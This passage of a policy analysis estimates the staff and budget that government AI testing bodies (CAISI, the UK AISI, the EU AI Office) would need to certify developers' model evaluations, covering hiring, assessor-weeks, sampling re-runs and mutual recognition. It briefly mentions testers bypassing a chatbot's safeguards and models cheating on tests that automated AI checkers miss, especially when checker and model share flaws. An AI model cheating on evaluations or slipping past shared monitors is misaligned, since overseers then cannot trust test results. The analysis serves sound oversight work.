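The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It listed the jobs the administration has given CAISI, estimated how many people each would take, and compared the result with staffing at organisations such as AISI. It assumed that everyone would earn $195,200, which is near the top of the ordinary civil service scale in Washington. It then multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, giving about $350,000 per person.

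Of the total, $24.6 million is for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $3.5 million for bringing experts into government, and $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries. The remaining $32 million pays for leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests but would have to drop many of CAISI's other jobs.

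IFP has campaigned for more CAISI funding and signed ARI's letter, but some of its assumptions seem to understate what an office that also had to certify tests would need. It expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that hacking tests need updating much sooner. IFP's percentages also imply a computing budget of roughly $6 million a year, enough for about 14 analyses like the one METR and Redwood Research did after OpenAI's July incident.

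Congress is considering much less. The House bill that would write CAISI into law would give it $20 million a year, the most that House appropriators currently allow. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told a hearing in July that the real need was closer to $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He had proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

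### Hiring against the companies

AISI pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, The New York Times reported in May 2026. EU job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, and a few have pay packages worth hundreds of millions. At the July hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn more in the private sector.

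Many people have nevertheless turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work at AISI. Its pay ceiling is almost identical to the salary IFP assumed for CAISI, so pay probably doesn't explain why AISI is so much bigger. The obvious reason is its larger budget, but AISI can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. CAISI requires US citizenship, according to NIST, and the Commission requires citizenship of an EU country. CAISI would also lose experience it can hardly spare if three senior officials move to the White House, a plan Reuters relayed.

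Hiring in Brussels is slow as well. In 2025 some applicants to the AI Office took other jobs while they waited months for an answer, and at least two of its staff left for AISI. That year the office had more than 125 people and planned to add 35 by December. In June 2026 the Commission said the office had "more than 140", so it had probably missed its target or lost people almost as fast as it hired them.

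AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. It predicts that the enforcement team will mostly act on complaints until it grows. That would be a poor basis for certification, since a developer's tests would go unexamined if nobody complained about them.

### What one assessment takes

The EU Code gives 20 business days as a guide, but assessors often get less. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. The gpt-oss reviewers had several weeks that year, but they didn't have to repeat OpenAI's experiment. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement in April 2026, but it didn't have to finish before a general release.

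Assessors can work faster when a single failure is enough to show a problem. In the spring of 2026, AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes much longer because it requires many failed attempts to elicit it.

Suppose a team repeats Tarn's hacking test in three weeks. One person runs the simulated network, two work on prompts and tools, and one reads the logs, for a total of 12 assessor-weeks. The computing is affordable, at roughly $10,000 for 50 attempts.

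Reading the logs is much harder. IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, partly to see whether it failed only because a question was flawed. Those 50 attempts could use 5 billion tokens. Even if 99% of those tokens came from the model rereading its earlier work, the rest would come to about 37 million words. A person reading 15,000 words an hour would need 2,500 hours, well over a working year.

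AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. This helps it test models whose weights anyone can download. But if Tarn keeps its weights on its own servers, AISI needs Tarn to set aside capacity for the tests, just when Tarn is preparing to serve its customers.

Laboratory work takes longest. A trial of whether a model helps volunteers carry out biological procedures would need a laboratory, safety approvals and enough volunteers for a meaningful comparison. The trial would be unlikely to fit into 20 business days, so assessors would have to start with an earlier version of the model.

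Certifiers would also need specialists. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy. Most staff in the EU's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose stated purpose is to detect and monitor biological threats. If ministers also asked it to check developers' tests, it would have a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic are giving it up to £200 million in model credits.

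### An illustration of the workload

The inputs to this calculation are assumptions. Suppose that a certifier covers six developers, each of which releases five models a year, and repeats the tests in four risk areas for each model. Five releases a year is realistic for the busiest companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between February and September 2026. If each risk area takes 12 assessor-weeks, the total for a year is

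6 × 5 × 4 × 12 = 1,440 assessor-weeks

An assessor who works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them building tests, doing research and training has 22 weeks left for assessments. The certifier would therefore need about 65 assessors, equal to as much as two thirds of AISI's technical staff and more than the EU's entire safety unit. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, they would cost about $23 million a year, which is more than twice what Congress gives CAISI but a quarter of AISI's budget.

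Even 65 people would be enough only if releases were evenly spaced. Each model occupies 16 people for three weeks, and about 28 of the 65 would be free for assessments at any one time. If release dates were random, two or more models would be under test about half the time, and testing them would take at least 32 people. The certifier would then have to interrupt its research, hire contractors or ask a developer to wait.

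Doubling any input except the time available doubles the number of assessors, but some inputs are much less certain than others. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 4 to 10 | 44 to 109 |
| Releases per developer each year | 3 to 8 | 39 to 105 |
| Risk areas | 3 to 6 | 49 to 98 |
| Share of working time spent on assessments | 75% to 25% | 44 to 131 |
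| Assessor-weeks per risk area | 2 to 40 | 11 to 218 |

The number of assessors that certification needs depends most on the depth of each assessment. Two assessor-weeks is one person spending two weeks on something like AISI's lightest tier of tests. Forty assessor-weeks is eight people working for five weeks, which is plausible for a test with outside experts. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on its small budget, which suggests that many of them were light. Nobody can say how many assessors are needed until a standard sets how thorough an assessment has to be.

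### Reviewing the method and re-running a sample

Repeating every test would waste effort on those that the developer had run well. Suppose instead that the certifier spends two assessor-weeks per risk area reviewing the developer's method and records, and repeats one test in five at random. The average falls to

2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 assessor-weeks

and the yearly total to 528, enough work for 24 people. The saving comes from relying on the developer's records, so it depends on the developer opening them.

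The review would catch many of Tarn's possible mistakes. A certifier who reads that each attempt had 10 million tokens can tell without repeating the test that the budget was too small. She needs the re-runs to find faults that are hard to spot by reading, such as uninspired prompts.

Under these assumptions Tarn runs 20 tests a year and the certifier repeats four of them. If five of the 20 have a fault that only a re-run would reveal, she has a 72% chance of picking at least one of those five. If only one does, her chance of picking it is 20%. She will therefore probably catch a developer that habitually tests badly but miss a single bad test, which could be the one for pathogens.

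The certifier could improve her odds by always repeating the tests on which a release decision depends. But she shouldn't repeat only the tests that scored close to a threshold, because a badly run test often produces a reassuringly low score. She still has to pick some tests at random, and Tarn must not learn which tests she has chosen until it has finished running them.

### Certifying the process

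A certifier could save more time by certifying how Tarn tests its models rather than certifying each model's tests. If it spends 40 assessor-weeks a year examining each developer's testing and repeats one test in ten, it needs 384 assessor-weeks in all, or about 17 people.

That saves only seven people compared with reviewing the method for every model, and the certificate is weaker. A procedure that brought out everything Tarn 4 could do might badly underestimate Tarn 5, for example if the new model can direct a team of agents and the procedure tests only a single agent. The certificate would have to lapse whenever a model gained an ability that the procedure wasn't designed to test, and Tarn's own tests might not reveal that ability. Process certification therefore seems best suited to minor updates, with a separate review for each major model.

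### Letting AI do the checking

AI tools could do much of the reading and some of the testing. If they halved the time each re-run takes, the certifier could repeat every test with about 33 people instead of 65. Tools are already indispensable for long transcripts, though the investigators at OpenAI found that theirs were often unreliable.

The main danger is that the tool shares the flaws it is meant to find. Suppose that Tarn's automated checker misses 20% of the cases in which a model cheated, and the certifier's tool also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, only 4% of cases get past both. If both tools are built on Tarn 4 and miss the same cases, 20% get past both, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. A certifier should at least use a model from a different developer. Even then, the errors may not be independent, because developers train their models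 on much of the same text.

A reviewer who uses a tool to check test transcripts can estimate how many faults it misses by planting known faults in some of them. If she plants 50 and the tool finds 40, it misses about 20% of faults like those. This doesn't measure how often the tool misses kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of, so people still need to read some transcripts that the tool has passed.

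### Sharing the work

Assessors can also save time by sharing software. AISI already gives away many of its testing tools, including a widely useful package called Inspect, so a new assessor doesn't have to build everything itself. Sharing software has a similar weakness to using AI checkers, because if Tarn and the certifier both use Inspect, a bug in it could distort both scores in the same way. Assessors should also share the software without the tasks, to keep the tasks out of training data.

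Mutual recognition would save more assessors. If Britain, the US and the EU each repeated every test, they would need about 195 assessors in total under the original assumptions, but only 65 if they accepted one another's results. They could also specialise, with one institute taking hacking tests and another biology. CAISI and AISI have already agreed to share research and model testing, and the EU's technology chief has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk.

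The main obstacles to this arrangement are political. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and parts of its testing are now classified. Other countries can't accept a certificate if they aren't allowed to see how the assessor reached it. Developers would also have a reason to take their models to the most lenient institute. The institutes could limit this by assigning models by lot and repeating some of one another's work, though the repeated work would use up part of the time saved. Mistakes would also spread further. If one institute wrongly approved Tarn's hacking test, every country in the arrangement would accept the result and none would have a reason to check it.
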